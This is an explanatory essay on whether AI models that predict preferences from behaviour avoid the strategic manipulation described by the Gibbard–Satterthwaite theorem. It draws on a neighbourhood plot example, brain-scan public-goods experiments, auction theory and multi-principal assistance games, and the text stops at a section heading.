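# Strategic manipulation when AI predicts preferences instead of collecting reports

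## What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem says, and what it means to predict a preference

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is a result in social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. It concerns strategic voting, as when a supporter of a hopeless candidate votes for a tolerable one who might win. The philosopher Allan Gibbard published a proof in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite published an independent one in 1975. They showed that when three or more outcomes are possible, every voting rule that doesn't involve chance either lets one person determine the outcome or sometimes lets a voter get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences.

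The theorem assumes that people report their preferences. Machine learning can instead estimate preferences from behavior, as shops, streaming services and political campaigns already do. Several writers have proposed using such estimates for collective decisions, with a model predicting the preferences that people would otherwise report on a ballot. Without a ballot, there appears to be nothing to misreport. The opportunity for strategy may then disappear, or it may only move to the data the model uses, depending on exactly what the theorem covers and what kind of prediction replaces the ballot.

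### The theorem and its conditions

An aggregation rule turns many people's preferences into one decision. In the theorem's setting, each of n voters submits a ranking of the alternatives, and the rule f assigns a single winner f(P₁, …, Pₙ) to every possible list of rankings. A voter manipulates the rule by submitting a false ranking that produces a winner they prefer to the one their true ranking would have produced. The rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever do this, whatever the others submit.

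Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, later restated the theorem as saying that any rule that picks one winner from ranked ballots without using chance is manipulable, is dictatorial, or cannot produce more than two different winners. A rule is dictatorial if a particular voter gets their favourite among the possible outcomes no matter how everyone else votes.

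The first condition, determinism, also applies to ties. Gibbard argued that asking whether a rule is manipulable makes no sense until we know how it breaks them. The requirement of three outcomes means that at least three alternatives must each be able to win under some combination of ballots, not just be listed. Preferences must also be unrestricted, which means the rule has to produce a winner for every ranking a voter might hold.

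The theorem confirmed a suspicion that Vlek's (2009) lecture slides on the proof, *Allan Gibbard*, trace to Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson. The two wrote in 1961 that a voting procedure immune to strategy seemed unlikely, but they could prove something similar only for a limited class of procedures.

### Nine residents and an empty plot

Nine residents have to decide what to build on an empty plot. They choose by plurality, so each names one option and the option with the most votes wins. Ties go to the park.

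| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Park | Library | Car park |
| Four | Library | Park | Car park |
| One (the ninth) | Car park | Library | Park |

If all nine vote honestly, the park and the library get four votes each, the car park gets one, and the tie-break gives the plot to the park, the ninth resident's last choice. If the ninth resident votes for the library instead, the library wins 5–4 and the resident gets their second choice. The ninth resident is pivotal, meaning that a change in that one ballot changes the outcome.

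Voting for the library is not always the ninth resident's best move, though. Suppose the other eight had cast three votes for the park, two for the library and three for the car park. The car park would then win with four votes if the ninth resident voted honestly, while a vote for the library would produce a three-way tie, which the park would win. The best vote depends on how the others vote, which a voter has to guess.

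A different voting rule only gives the opportunity to manipulate to someone else. With three options, the Borda count awards two points for every first place and one for every second. On honest ballots, the library wins with 13 points, against 12 for the park and 2 for the car park. But if any one of the four park supporters ranks the library last, behind the car park, the library drops to 12 points and the park wins the tie-break. Shah, who teaches computer science at Toronto, works through a similar case with three voters in his lecture slides, and quotes Borda's reply to his critics, that his scheme was "intended only for honest men".

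### Game forms, dominant strategies and the revelation principle

Gibbard derived the voting result from a broader theorem, which matters more when there are no ballots. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) introduced the game form, in which each person chooses an action and the actions together determine the outcome. An action could be casting a ballot or bidding in an auction. Formally, a game form is a function g from S₁ × … × Sₙ to a set X of outcomes, where Sᵢ is the set of actions open to person i. Unlike a game, it does not specify people's preferences over the outcomes.

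An action is dominant for someone if it serves that person's goals at least as well as any other action would, whatever anyone else does. A game form is straightforward if every person has a dominant action for every preference they might hold. Plurality among the nine residents is not straightforward, because the ninth resident does best by voting for the library in one situation and for the car park in another. Gibbard's theorem is that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes is dictatorial. The voting result follows because an honest ranking is a dominant action under a strategyproof rule. Such a rule is therefore a straightforward game form, and with at least three possible winners it must have a dictator.

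The proof, as Vlek sets it out, turns any straightforward game form with three or more outcomes back into a voting rule. It first picks a dominant action for each person and each preference. Given a list of rankings, the voting rule selects the outcome that the matching actions produce. This rule also yields a collective ranking. To compare two alternatives, we move both to the top of everyone's list, keep each person's order between them, and see which one wins. Gibbard showed that the collective ranking meets every condition of Arrow's impossibility theorem except the ban on dictators. Arrow had already proved that no method of merging rankings of three or more alternatives can satisfy all of those conditions together, so the collective ranking must have a dictator. That person is also a dictator in the original game form.

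As Vlek points out, a game form is manipulable only relative to a convention that specifies which action honestly expresses each preference. The convention is obvious for a ballot, but web browsing has none, even though browsing counts as an action in Gibbard's sense once it helps determine an outcome. Manipulation therefore needs a definition that works without a ballot: choosing a report or behaviour because of its effect on the collective decision, when one would otherwise have chosen differently.

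Under the revelation principle, any outcome that people reach by sending messages in an elaborate procedure can also be reached by a simple one in which they truthfully report their preferences. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), written to explain that year's economics prize, credits the first version of the principle to Gibbard and sketches a proof. The proof starts with any procedure in which each person has settled on the message that serves them best, and adds an intermediary. Each person tells the intermediary their preferences, and the intermediary sends the message that a person with those preferences would have sent. If everyone tells the truth, the messages are the same as before, and so is the outcome. Nobody gains by lying, because a lie only makes the intermediary send a message that the person could have sent before and chose not to.

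Changing the format of the messages therefore cannot avoid the theorem. If a procedure with three or more outcomes gave everyone a dominant action, the version with the intermediary would be a strategyproof voting rule, and so a dictatorship. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979) proved the principle for dominant strategies in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*. They also cautioned that, although telling the truth is a dominant strategy in the intermediary's version, there may be others, and those can lead to unintended outcomes. This problem arises only when people are indifferent between some of the options.

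The principle does not make plurality strategyproof. An intermediary acting for the ninth resident would vote for the library if it expected the other eight to split evenly between park and library. The resident is truthful to the intermediary because the intermediary votes strategically for them.

### How much strategy the theorem implies

For any rule that meets its conditions, the theorem guarantees at least one combination of preferences under which at least one voter could gain by misreporting. It does not establish how often such combinations occur. Vlek lists ordinary reasons why people may not misreport even when they could gain, among them ignorance and integrity. A manipulated outcome is also not necessarily worse for the group. Five of the nine residents prefer the library to the park, so the ninth resident's insincere vote produces the result that a majority favours.

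*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) gives a lower bound on how often a randomly chosen false ranking helps the voter who submits it, assuming every voter's ranking is drawn uniformly at random. If turning the voting rule into a dictatorship, or into a rule with only two possible winners, would require changing the winner in at least a fraction ε of cases, then the voters' probabilities of gaining from a false ranking add up to at least a constant times ε⁶. The constant is extremely small. For rules that treat the alternatives alike, the bound improves to a more reasonable constant times ε².

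Mossel and Rácz (2018), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, extended the result to any number of alternatives k ≥ 3. They showed that if a rule for n voters is at distance ε from the nearest rule that nobody can manipulate, a random set of rankings is open to manipulation with probability at least ε¹⁵/(10³⁹n⁶⁷k¹⁶⁶). For nine voters and three alternatives, this lower bound is less than one in 10¹⁸². Mossel and Rácz say that the bound is not tight. They wanted to show that the probability shrinks no faster than polynomially as the numbers of voters and alternatives grow, because an exponential decline would have made manipulation negligible.

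The frequency can be far higher than the guaranteed minimum. With nine voters, three options, plurality and random rankings, some voter could gain by misreporting in about 28 percent of cases, by direct count, if ties between the library and the car park go to the library. The chance that any one voter could do so shrinks in large electorates. Friedgut and colleagues note that under plurality a single voter can manipulate the result in at most a share of cases proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters, so an electorate a hundred times larger has a tenth of that upper limit.

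All of these figures assume uniformly random preferences, which real electorates don't have. Friedgut and colleagues concede that no such bound could hold for every pattern of preferences, since a population's rankings might happen to leave no opportunity for manipulation. Computer scientists have also tried to protect against manipulation by finding rules under which a profitable lie is computationally hard to work out. But these hardness results concern worst cases, and with three options a voter has only five false rankings to try.

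### The standard exits

The simplest way to avoid strategic voting is to offer only two options, but then somebody has to choose which two. If the residents remove the car park from the list, the ninth resident votes for the library, which wins 5–4, and nobody could have gained by voting for the option they like less.

Another way around the theorem is to restrict the preferences that people may hold. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it lies from his or her favourite in either direction. The nine residents fit this pattern with the library placed between the park and the car park, because nobody ranks the library last. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, presents the median voter scheme as strategyproof on such a domain. The scheme lines up the nine favourites from park to car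 park and picks the fifth, which is the library. A park supporter who names something else either leaves the result unchanged or moves it further from the park, and the ninth resident can change it only by naming the park, which is worse for that resident. The guarantee assumes that everyone's preferences fit the line, so it no longer applies if even one resident ranks the library last.

A voting rule can also avoid the theorem's result by using chance. Gibbard gave three examples in his 1977 paper. In the first, every ballot goes into a hat and the first choice on the ballot drawn wins. That gives the park and the library four chances in nine each and the car park one. If the ninth resident named the library instead, that one chance would only move from their favourite to their second choice. In the second, two options are drawn from the hat and the ballots decide between them by majority.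 The library would win two times in three and the park one time in three. A false ranking can change the result only by giving the win to whichever of the two options the voter likes less. In the third, a coin toss decides which of these two methods to use.

Gibbard called these schemes unattractive, and proved that every strategyproof scheme based on strict rankings is a lottery over schemes in which either a single voter has all the influence or the result is limited to two fixed options. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes another method, by Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, that uses money. People report what a public project is worth to them and pay a charge calculated from everyone else's reports, which makes telling the truth a dominant strategy. This works only if how much people value the project does not depend on their wealth, and the charges generally do not add up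 to the project's cost.

None of these exits relies on knowing what people want without asking them.

### What would take the ballot's place

A person's footprint is the record of their behaviour: purchases, clicks, movements and writing. A predictor is a model that maps a footprint to an estimate of that person's preferences. Online voting guides already match people with parties, but they rely on questionnaires. In *Would you let an AI vote for you?*, published by the World Economic Forum in 2019, Mortimer and Mols observed that questionnaires such as the Australian broadcaster ABC's Vote Compass make sense mainly to people who already follow politics. They proposed a tool that would instead use browsing history, shopping habits, location data and social media activity, on the voter's own terms. It would produce a personal how-to-vote card, modelled on those that parties issue where voters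 rank the candidates. The voter would still fill in the ballot. Mortimer and Mols knew of no such tool at the time.

Other proposals would have software cast the vote itself. In 2018 César Hidalgo, a scholar of complex systems, proposed what he called augmented democracy, in which each citizen has a software agent that votes on legislation as its owner would. Bruce Schneier, in *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks*, a 2023 essay, compared the ballot to a restaurant menu because both force detailed wishes into a few fixed options and lose most of the information. He imagined a pocket device that continually votes on its owner's behalf on issues large and small, but conceded that this was still science fiction.

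Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders developed the idea in more detail in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from their book on AI and democracy. Their proxy learns from its owner's voting history and past conversations, and needs to ask the owner only when these leave the owner's position unclear. The owner can correct its guesses, and each correction also adjusts how often it checks in. In the most ambitious version, millions of proxies debate and vote on legislation in a single assembly. Schneier and Sanders present the proxy first as an adviser, and call letting it cast votes far more speculative.

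In these proposals, predicting a "preference" can mean estimating how a person ranks the options or how that person would vote. The two differ when people vote strategically, which is the behaviour the theorem concerns. If the ninth resident has voted for the library in past contests of this kind, a model trained on the voting record will predict another vote for the library, having learned the resident's strategy along with their taste. Behaviour does not necessarily reveal what people want, because habit, fatigue, context and strategy also shape it. The Stanford chapter calls this general difficulty the inversion problem.

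### Three designs

The most radical design is a central predictor that feeds an aggregation rule. Some authority collects the footprints b₁ to bₙ, the predictor h turns each into an estimated ranking, and the rule picks f(h(b₁), …, h(bₙ)). For the nine residents, the footprints might include walks, library loans and parking fees. If the estimates match the table of preferences, plurality gives 4–4–1 and the park wins, and the ninth resident has no ballot to cast to change the result. Dasgupta and colleagues note at the start of their paper that the incentive problem arises because the planner does not know people's preferences, and that if these were public the planner could trivially carry out any rule. Much of this design's appeal is that it is meant to create that situation by inference. None of the proposals just described goes quite this far. Mortimer and Mols's tool would supply the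 predictor but leave the decision to ordinary ballots.

A personal stand-in is a model, nowadays usually a language model, set up to answer or vote as one particular person would. Hidalgo's agents and Schneier and Sanders's proxy are examples. The voting rule stays in place, and the model casts the vote. How accurately it can do this is an empirical question, but it also differs from a central predictor because it works for its owner, who can instruct it. It may therefore have reason to vote strategically on the owner's behalf, as the revelation principle's intermediary does. If the ninth resident's stand-in learns that the other eight are evenly split, it serves its owner best by voting for the library. A central predictor running plurality on the same resident's true ranking would count a vote for the car park.

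The third design keeps the human ballot and uses a prediction only to check it, much as banks flag card payments that do not fit a customer's history. In the example, the predictor estimates that the ninth resident wants a car park, but the ballot names the library, so it is flagged. A resident who had simply changed his or her mind would be flagged too. Schneier and Sanders have the check run the other way, with the owner correcting the machine's guess. If the machine checks the person, much depends on what officials do with a flagged ballot. Asking the voter to confirm it leaves the voter in charge, but discarding it in effect lets the predictor overrule the voter, which gives people a reason to manipulate the footprint behind the prediction even though everyone still has a ballot.

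## The case that prediction escapes the theorem

Gibbard's theorem concerns outcomes that depend on what people choose to do. But people don't choose everything about themselves that others can measure. Nobody picks their date of birth, few people can control how their pupils respond to a picture, and nobody can now change what they bought last year. If a predictor uses only such information, the people whose preferences it estimates can't do anything to influence the decision.

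Let the outcome be g(s₁, …, sₙ; ω), where sᵢ is person i's action and ω is everything the system measures that people cannot alter. If a predictor uses only ω, then each value of ω allows only one outcome, whatever people do, so the theorem's requirement of three possible outcomes is not met. The winner can still differ between populations because ω differs, and nobody is a dictator.

This kind of immunity is easy to get. A rule that chose the park whenever the residents' average height exceeded 1.70 metres would be just as hard to manipulate, but it would be useless because height doesn't reflect what residents want. The argument therefore also needs the premise that information people don't choose tracks their preferences closely enough to base a decision on it, and this premise is harder to establish.

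### Is the theorem only about ranked lists?

A more ambitious argument, found in online discussions of voting theory, is that prediction escapes the theorem even when people choose the behaviour used to make it. On this view, Gibbard assumed that each voter submits a single ranked list at a single election, whereas machine-learning models use richer data. They convert each person's record into a long list of numbers, so that similar people get similar numbers, and they succeed at tasks for which a ranking alone would be wholly inadequate. An impossibility proved for rankings might therefore not apply to them. Supporters propose a strict version of the bank-style check on ballots, which would group voters by their lifetime profiles and ignore any ballot that doesn't fit the voter's group.

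The premise is right about the voting result but wrong about the broader theorem on game forms behind it. According to Vlek's summary, that theorem covers every procedure without chance in which people's choices of "contingency plans for action" determine an outcome. A contingency plan can cover a lifetime of shopping, reading and travelling. The string of numbers is computed from that conduct, so it is an intermediate step between actions and outcome, as a tally is between ballots and a winner. If people can choose their conduct, and it can lead to at least three outcomes, the theorem applies however rich the data.

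Discarding odd ballots doesn't help much either. Suppose the ninth resident's profile shows only a dislike of parks. Two rankings fit, one with the car park first and one with the library first, so the system accepts the insincere vote for the library, which wins 5–4. If the profile is so precise that only one ranking fits, the ballot no longer matters and the predictor makes the decision. The comparison with banks is also weaker than it looks, because a thief with a stolen card usually doesn't know the owner's habits, but strategic voters know their own. Protection has to come from the voter's inability to change the profile, whatever the profile's format.

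### Brain scans and a public good

The closest real demonstration used brain scans. In *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*, Krajbich, Camerer and colleagues (2009) studied how a group decides whether to buy something that all its members will enjoy whether or not they pay. If people's share of the cost rises with the value they report, they have a reason to report too little. The Caltech team tried to remove that reason by predicting the values from the scans as well as asking for them. Krajbich's doctoral thesis (2011) describes the experiment in detail.

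Ten volunteers each played 50 rounds, one person at a time, inside a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks brain activity. In each round a screen showed how much an abstract public good would be worth to the volunteer. This value was equally likely to be Low ($0 to $2) or High ($8 to $10). A second screen gave the size of the group, from 5 to 25 people, and the cost of the good, always $5 per member. The volunteer then had three seconds to report High or Low, and was free to lie. Afterwards the experimenters formed groups by combining answers from different volunteers. A group bought the good if its reported values, counted as $9 for High and $1 for Low, added up to more than the cost. Each member then earned their own value in real money, less a tax.

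The tax depended on the report and on a prediction from the scan. For each round, a computer program learned from the volunteer's other 49 rounds how their brain responded to High and Low values and then classified that round. Someone who reported High paid $1 if the prediction was also High and $16 if it was Low. Someone who reported Low received $20 if the prediction was Low but paid $30 if it was High. The group split any surplus or shortfall equally.

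### Why a poor prediction can be good enough

The predictions were not much better than coin tosses. In an earlier calibration experiment, with 14 people who did not know that anyone was predicting their values, the program was right 60 percent of the time, and the team told the ten volunteers this figure. Even at that accuracy, a person with a High value saves $3 on average by reporting it honestly. The expected tax is 0.6 × $1 + 0.4 × $16 = $7 for reporting High and 0.6 × $30 − 0.4 × $20 = $10 for reporting Low.

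| Accuracy of the prediction | High value, honest | High value, lying | Low value, honest | Low value, lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | pays $8.50 | pays $5 | pays $5 | pays $8.50 |
| 60% | pays $7 | pays $10 | pays nothing | pays $10 |
| 70% | pays $5.50 | pays $15 | receives $5 | pays $11.50 |

These are expected taxes before the group splits the surplus or shortfall. Splitting it shrinks the differences slightly (the $3 becomes $2.40 in a group of five). With accuracy p, a High type pays 16 − 15p if honest and 50p − 20 if lying. The two are equal at p = 36/65, or about 55 percent, and below that High types do better by lying. Krajbich also checked the cases in which one person's report decides whether the group buys the good, and found that at 60 percent accuracy, honesty still gives the higher expected payoff, whatever the others report.

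The scheme works because each report is in effect a bet on what the scan will show. People with High and Low values face different odds, so the organiser can set the stakes to make honesty the better bet for both, without having to catch individual lies. In Caltech's 2009 announcement, Krajbich stressed that the scan was not a lie detector and only estimated values, which the team then compared with the reports.

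The volunteers were honest in 96.5 percent of rounds when their value was Low and 99.5 percent when it was High. Their groups achieved 93 percent of the benefit that a planner who knew everyone's values could have secured. Krajbich calculated that the best scheme without scans, subject to the same requirements, would have achieved 23 percent.

The evidence about behaviour is stronger than the evidence about the scanner. In the main experiment the program classified 56 percent of rounds correctly, with a standard error of four percentage points. That is one and a half standard errors above pure guessing, so the calibration experiment provides better evidence that the scans carried information. The volunteers, who had no feedback, estimated the accuracy at 64 percent. They had also seen worked calculations showing that honesty would earn them the most. The experiment shows that people respond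 to such an incentive when they understand and believe it. A broken scanner would presumably have produced the same reports as long as the volunteers trusted it.

### Betting on a correlated signal

Cremer and McLean (1988) worked out the underlying principle for auctions in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*. They considered bidders who have information about each other that the seller lacks, and identified exactly when a well-designed auction earns the seller as much, on average, as if the seller knew what every bidder was willing to pay.

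A painting with a single potential buyer shows how this is possible. The painting is worth either $10 or $4 to the buyer, and the seller will later see a signal, High or Low, that matches the buyer's value 60 percent of the time. If the seller simply asked, the buyer would always say $4. The seller can instead attach a bet to each answer. A buyer who says $10 pays $10, then wins $12 if the signal is High and loses $18 if it is Low. An honest buyer breaks even on this bet on average, since 0.6 × $12 − 0.4 × $18 = 0. A buyer who says $4 pays $4 and takes the opposite bet, winning $12 on Low and losing $18 on High. A buyer who values the painting at $10 but says $4 saves $6 on the price and loses an average of $6 on the bet. With slightly higher stakes, lying loses money on average, so the seller learns the truth and collects the painting's full value.

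In principle any signal better than chance will do, but the bet must grow quickly as the signal weakens. If the signal is right only 51 percent of the time, the seller needs a bet in which the buyer wins $147 or loses $153 to cancel the same $6 gain from lying. Few buyers would accept that for a $10 painting. Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, cites an earlier proof that the result fails if bidders dislike risk or if there is a limit on what they can lose.

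The seller also has to know the probabilities involved. In *Maximizing Revenue with Limited Correlation*, Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo (2016) cite their earlier finding that even slight uncertainty about the bidder's beliefs can leave the best such scheme no better than a take-it-or-leave-it price. They also note that bidders break even only on average. If the seller must guarantee that no bidder ever loses money, full extraction is generally impossible.

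Krajbich's thesis adapts the method to signals measured directly from each person, so that honesty no longer depends on what people believe about one another. Honesty can then be made the best policy as long as different values produce different odds over the signal's readings. To also guarantee that nobody expects to lose by taking part, no value's odds can be a weighted average of the odds for other values. A signal that reads only High or Low can meet this condition for two possible values but not for three, because one set of odds always lies between the other two. Three options can be ranked in six ways, so predicting rankings would require a signal with more than two possible readings.

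### How far the method extends

In *Exploring the scope of neurometrically informed mechanism design*, Krajbich, Camerer and Rangel (2017) reported that the approach still worked with many possible values and actions, and with the degrees of risk and loss aversion found in most of their sample. Krajbich's thesis describes two experiments on these questions, both of which used simulated signals instead of a scanner.

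In the first, 50 students had values of $1 or $9, and the signal was right 80 percent of the time. They reported honestly in 98 percent of cases when the value was $1 and 88 percent when it was $9. They also voted on whether to use the scheme. Everyone voted yes when their value was $9, but 22 percent voted no when it was $1. At that value, an honest report carried a one-in-five risk of a $14.67 charge. Loss aversion explains little of the opposition. By Krajbich's estimates, only seven students were loss-averse enough to have reason to refuse, and two of them voted no.

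The second experiment assigned 30 students whole-number values from 1 to 20 and let groups of five decide how much to spend on the good. When students paid what they reported, they understated their values by 5.5 on average, and the understatement grew over the rounds. With the signal, which could fall anywhere within 10 of the true value, each student also paid the square of the gap between signal and report, minus the average of the others' squared gaps. Understating by d saves d but raises the expected charge by d², and it also reduces spending on the good, so with whole-number reports a student can't expect to gain from it. Average understatement fell to 0.02, and efficiency was 99.95 percent, compared with 88 percent without the signal.

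### How close this comes to voting without ballots

The Caltech team overcame an impossibility result about public goods, not the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Economists had shown that no scheme based on reports alone can always do four things together: buy the public good exactly when it is worth its cost, make honesty a dominant strategy, cover the cost exactly, and leave nobody worse off for taking part. The Clarke–Groves charges already make honesty dominant, and the scans made it possible to also balance the budget and leave no participant worse off.

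The method also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a person whatever the group decides, so that a large enough tax can outweigh any gain from lying. The nine residents voting on the empty plot face no such tax. The only penalty within the vote itself is to discount a suspect ballot.

The experimenters still collected reports. Those reports alone determined whether a group bought the good, while the predictions affected only the taxes. The experiment is therefore an example of checking a ballot against a prediction, with a fine for mismatches. If a group of five had relied instead on predictions that were 60 percent accurate, it would have made the right decision only about 57 percent of the time, by direct calculation.

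Errors matter less in a large population because they partly cancel out. In Caltech's announcement, Antonio Rangel, who led the research, imagined replacing a vote on funding a new highway with scans of a random sample of the people who would benefit from it. Suppose the highway is worth building if more than half the population places a High value on it, and 60 percent do. Scans with 60 percent accuracy would then classify 52 percent of people as High. The organisers would need about 2,500 scans to distinguish that from an even split by two standard errors, and they would have to know the scanner's accuracy in advance.

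### What could replace the scanner

Outside the laboratory, no one knows the true values that a predictor should learn from. The experimenters could tell the program which scans belonged to High rounds because they had assigned the values themselves. A predictor of the ninth resident's value for a car park would have to learn from earlier choices or statements, which may themselves have been strategic.

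People must also be unable to control the signal. The volunteers were allowed to try, although according to Krajbich's instructions, making their brain activity noisier would only cost them money. But a High type who could make the scan read Low, and who also reported Low, would have received $20 instead of paying an expected $7. The volunteers also had to keep their eyes open and look at the screen, whereas a citizen who did not want to be read could look away.

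Krajbich suggests cheaper measurements, including pupil dilation, skin conductance and facial muscle activity. Organisers could also save money by measuring only a random sample of people, chosen after everyone has reported, and scaling up the taxes that depend on the signal. If they scanned one person in ten, those taxes would have to be ten times as large, which would make the problem of risk worse.

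Demographic data cost even less to collect, and people cannot change their age or birthplace. But they mostly indicate what similar people want. Two neighbours with the same details get the same predicted ranking, and if one of them disagrees with it, the data will not show it. Records of behaviour are more individual, but people can change their behaviour. Krajbich accepts that these records could serve as signals, provided people don't know what the signals are and can't manipulate them, and concludes that they "would have to be collected covertly".

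### Why old data surprises people only once

The most practical version of the escape uses data that already exist, which can meet these conditions without any new covert collection. Suppose the council decides the plot's future from records of last year's walks, library loans and parking fees, and tells the residents only afterwards. They chose that behaviour, but not with this decision in mind, and they can't change it now. For this one decision, the records therefore belong in ω as securely as a birth date does, and they contain far more information about what each resident wants.

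This escape works only if residents don't expect it, however. Once they know that the council decides things this way, their next loan or parking fee may affect a future decision, which makes it an action in Gibbard's sense. The council could keep using last year's records, which residents can no longer change. But people change their minds, newcomers have no records, and old parking fees may have no bearing on the next question. Newer data would be more relevant, but residents would have produced them knowing how they might be used. Residents would also find it hard to believe a promise never to use the new data, because the council had already used their records without warning.

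Even the first use is safe only if residents cannot edit the records after the announcement. Suppose the council announces its plan and lets people remove items they consider private. The ninth resident deletes the parking fees and keeps the library loans. The predictor then ranks the library first for that resident, and the library wins 5–4. If residents could withdraw only their whole record, this particular move would fail, because without the ninth resident the count is 4–4 and the tie-break still gives the plot to the park.

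## The case that gaming moves from the ballot to the data

Once the residents know the council decides from their records, someone who cares enough about the plot may borrow a library book just to add to the evidence. On this view, taking away the ballot changes how people act strategically but doesn't stop them from doing it.

With bᵢ for resident i's behaviour, h for the predictor and f for the aggregation rule, as before, the whole chain from behaviour to winner is a single function:

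g(b₁, …, bₙ) = f(h(b₁), …, h(bₙ)).

This function takes one choice from each person and returns an outcome. It is therefore a game form, and Gibbard's 1973 theorem applies to it even though nobody votes.

### Library loans in place of ballots

Suppose the town already has a park, a library and a car park elsewhere. The predictor ranks the three options for the new plot by how often each resident used the existing ones over the past three months. If the ninth resident didn't try to influence the prediction, they would park 20 times, borrow 8 books and take 1 walk in the park, which gives the correct ranking. If the other eight residents' records also give correct rankings, the park and the library get 4 votes each under plurality, the car park gets 1, and the park wins the tie-break.

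If the ninth resident borrowed 13 more books, they would have 21 loans, and the predictor would put the library first. The library would then win 5–4, as it did when the resident cast an insincere ballot. This is manipulation in the sense defined earlier, because the resident would not have borrowed those books if the decision about the plot had not depended on them.

The extra loans can also backfire, just as an insincere ballot can. If the other eight records split 3–2–3 between the park, the library and the car park, the resident's ordinary habits would win the plot for the car park, while 21 loans would give it to the park. To get the best available result, the resident's record must put the library first in the first case and the car park first in the second. The resident therefore has no dominant footprint and has to guess what the neighbours' records look like.

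People can also game the predictions by doing less. A park supporter who stops borrowing books and occasionally parks a car in town will appear to rank the library last, which under the Borda count is enough to give the park the plot. This would be hard to catch, since people stop borrowing books for many reasons.

### The proof

Assume that behaviour is free, meaning that people care which option wins and not at all what they do to bring it about. Assume also that the system is straightforward, so that for every ranking P that person i might hold, some behaviour σᵢ(P) is best for i whatever the others do. Now add the revelation principle's intermediary, here a clerk who turns each person's ranking into the matching behaviour. Vlek writes the resulting voting rule as the composition v = g∘σ, or in full

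v(P₁, …, Pₙ) = g(σ₁(P₁), …, σₙ(Pₙ)).

By the revelation principle, nobody can gain by lying to the clerk, so v is strategyproof. The rule v can also produce every outcome that footprints can. Suppose some combination of behaviours makes the library win, and everyone ranks the library first. If people then switch one at a time to the behaviour the clerk would choose for them, the library keeps winning, because each person already has their favourite outcome and the clerk's choice does at least as well for them. Once everyone has switched, the outcome is the one v gives, so v can produce the library. Therefore, if three options can win from footprints, three can win under v, and v is a dictatorship by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

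The dictator controls the original system too. Suppose the dictator behaves like someone who wants the library, but the others' behaviour makes the park win. If we switch the others, one at a time, to the behaviour that is best for people who put the park first, the park keeps winning by the same reasoning. But then v would choose the park over its dictator's first choice, which is impossible.

The proof does not depend on how h works, so h could be a neural network, or it could compare each resident with the other eight before estimating anyone's ranking. It could even choose a winner directly from the data, without estimating rankings.

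Limiting the choice to two options, a standard way to prevent strategic voting, also works less well for footprints than for ballots. With two options and majority rule, an honest ballot is always a voter's best ballot. A system that uses footprints is still straightforward, because each resident has a best record, but that record may differ from the one they would naturally leave. For example, if the predictor counts only loans, a library supporter who buys books and seldom borrows them would do best to start borrowing.

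### Could a better predictor see through the act?

Even a predictor that correctly infers people's rankings whenever they behave naturally can be manipulated. A good model might detect 13 loans in a hurry, or books returned within the hour. But the ninth resident can instead copy what genuine library supporters do, at the same pace and with the same visits to the reading room. The predictor then receives the same data as it would from a genuine supporter, so it must return the same estimate, with the library ranked first.

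With this kind of accuracy, voters can behave in ways that make the predictor estimate any false ranking they could have written on a ballot. If they lose nothing by changing their behaviour, the footprint system is therefore exactly as open to manipulation as the ballot, and the earlier figure of 28 percent for plurality among nine residents applies to it too. A less accurate predictor could create more or fewer opportunities for manipulation, and one that ignored behaviour would create none.

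The council could allow for the trick by counting some apparent library supporters as drivers in disguise. But genuine library supporters would leave the same records, so the council would miscount some of them too, and they might then have to exaggerate their own borrowing to be believed. A predictor that makes this adjustment is still a function from behaviour to estimates, so the proof covers it. It would help if library supporters did things that drivers could not copy, or could copy only with more difficulty or expense, but the proof assumes that anyone can behave in any way without either.

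Another possible defence is secrecy, since people can't easily game a model they don't understand. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) accept that voters may have less incentive to manipulate if they know little about one another's preferences or about the voting rule. But they warn that designers often can't guarantee this, and compare relying on voters' ignorance to relying on obscurity for computer security.

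### Learning from several demonstrators

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) applied Gibbard's result to machines that learn by watching people. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone performing a task and infers a reward function, which scores situations and actions so that the observed behaviour is the best available. A robot can then pursue the same reward. A single demonstrator wants the robot to learn correctly, but the paper considers several demonstrators with different wishes and a robot that tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. Each would like the robot to favour their own wishes, so each may have a reason to mislead it.

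Each person supplies one trajectory, a sequence of situations and actions, and the robot responds with a trajectory of its own, so the demonstrations serve as ballots. The robot's response may involve chance, which the 1973 theorem does not cover, and Gibbard's 1977 result on voting with chance covers only ranked ballots. The team relied on a third result, from Gibbard's *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978). It applies to any game form with finitely many people, actions and alternatives that gives everyone a dominant action, and it reaches much the same conclusion as the 1977 result, that the game form is a lottery over one-person and two-outcome schemes.

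Fickinger and colleagues state the theorem for "versatile" trajectories, roughly those that remain dominant when a person's utilities change slightly. For these trajectories, every straightforward way of learning from demonstrations is a lottery of the kind Gibbard described, which they call unacceptable. The 1978 result also suits digital footprints better than the 1973 one because many machine-learning models produce their answers partly by chance. Its requirement of finitely many actions is easy to meet, since a digital record of limited length can take only finitely many forms.

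The problem can arise even when people's behaviour has direct consequences for them. In an earlier version of the work, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) modelled people as benefiting from both the demonstration itself and what the robot does afterwards. They showed that the theorem for systems without chance still holds if people put little enough weight on the demonstration. As a remedy, they propose learning from demonstrations that matter a great deal to the people who give them.

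### How to work out the best distortion

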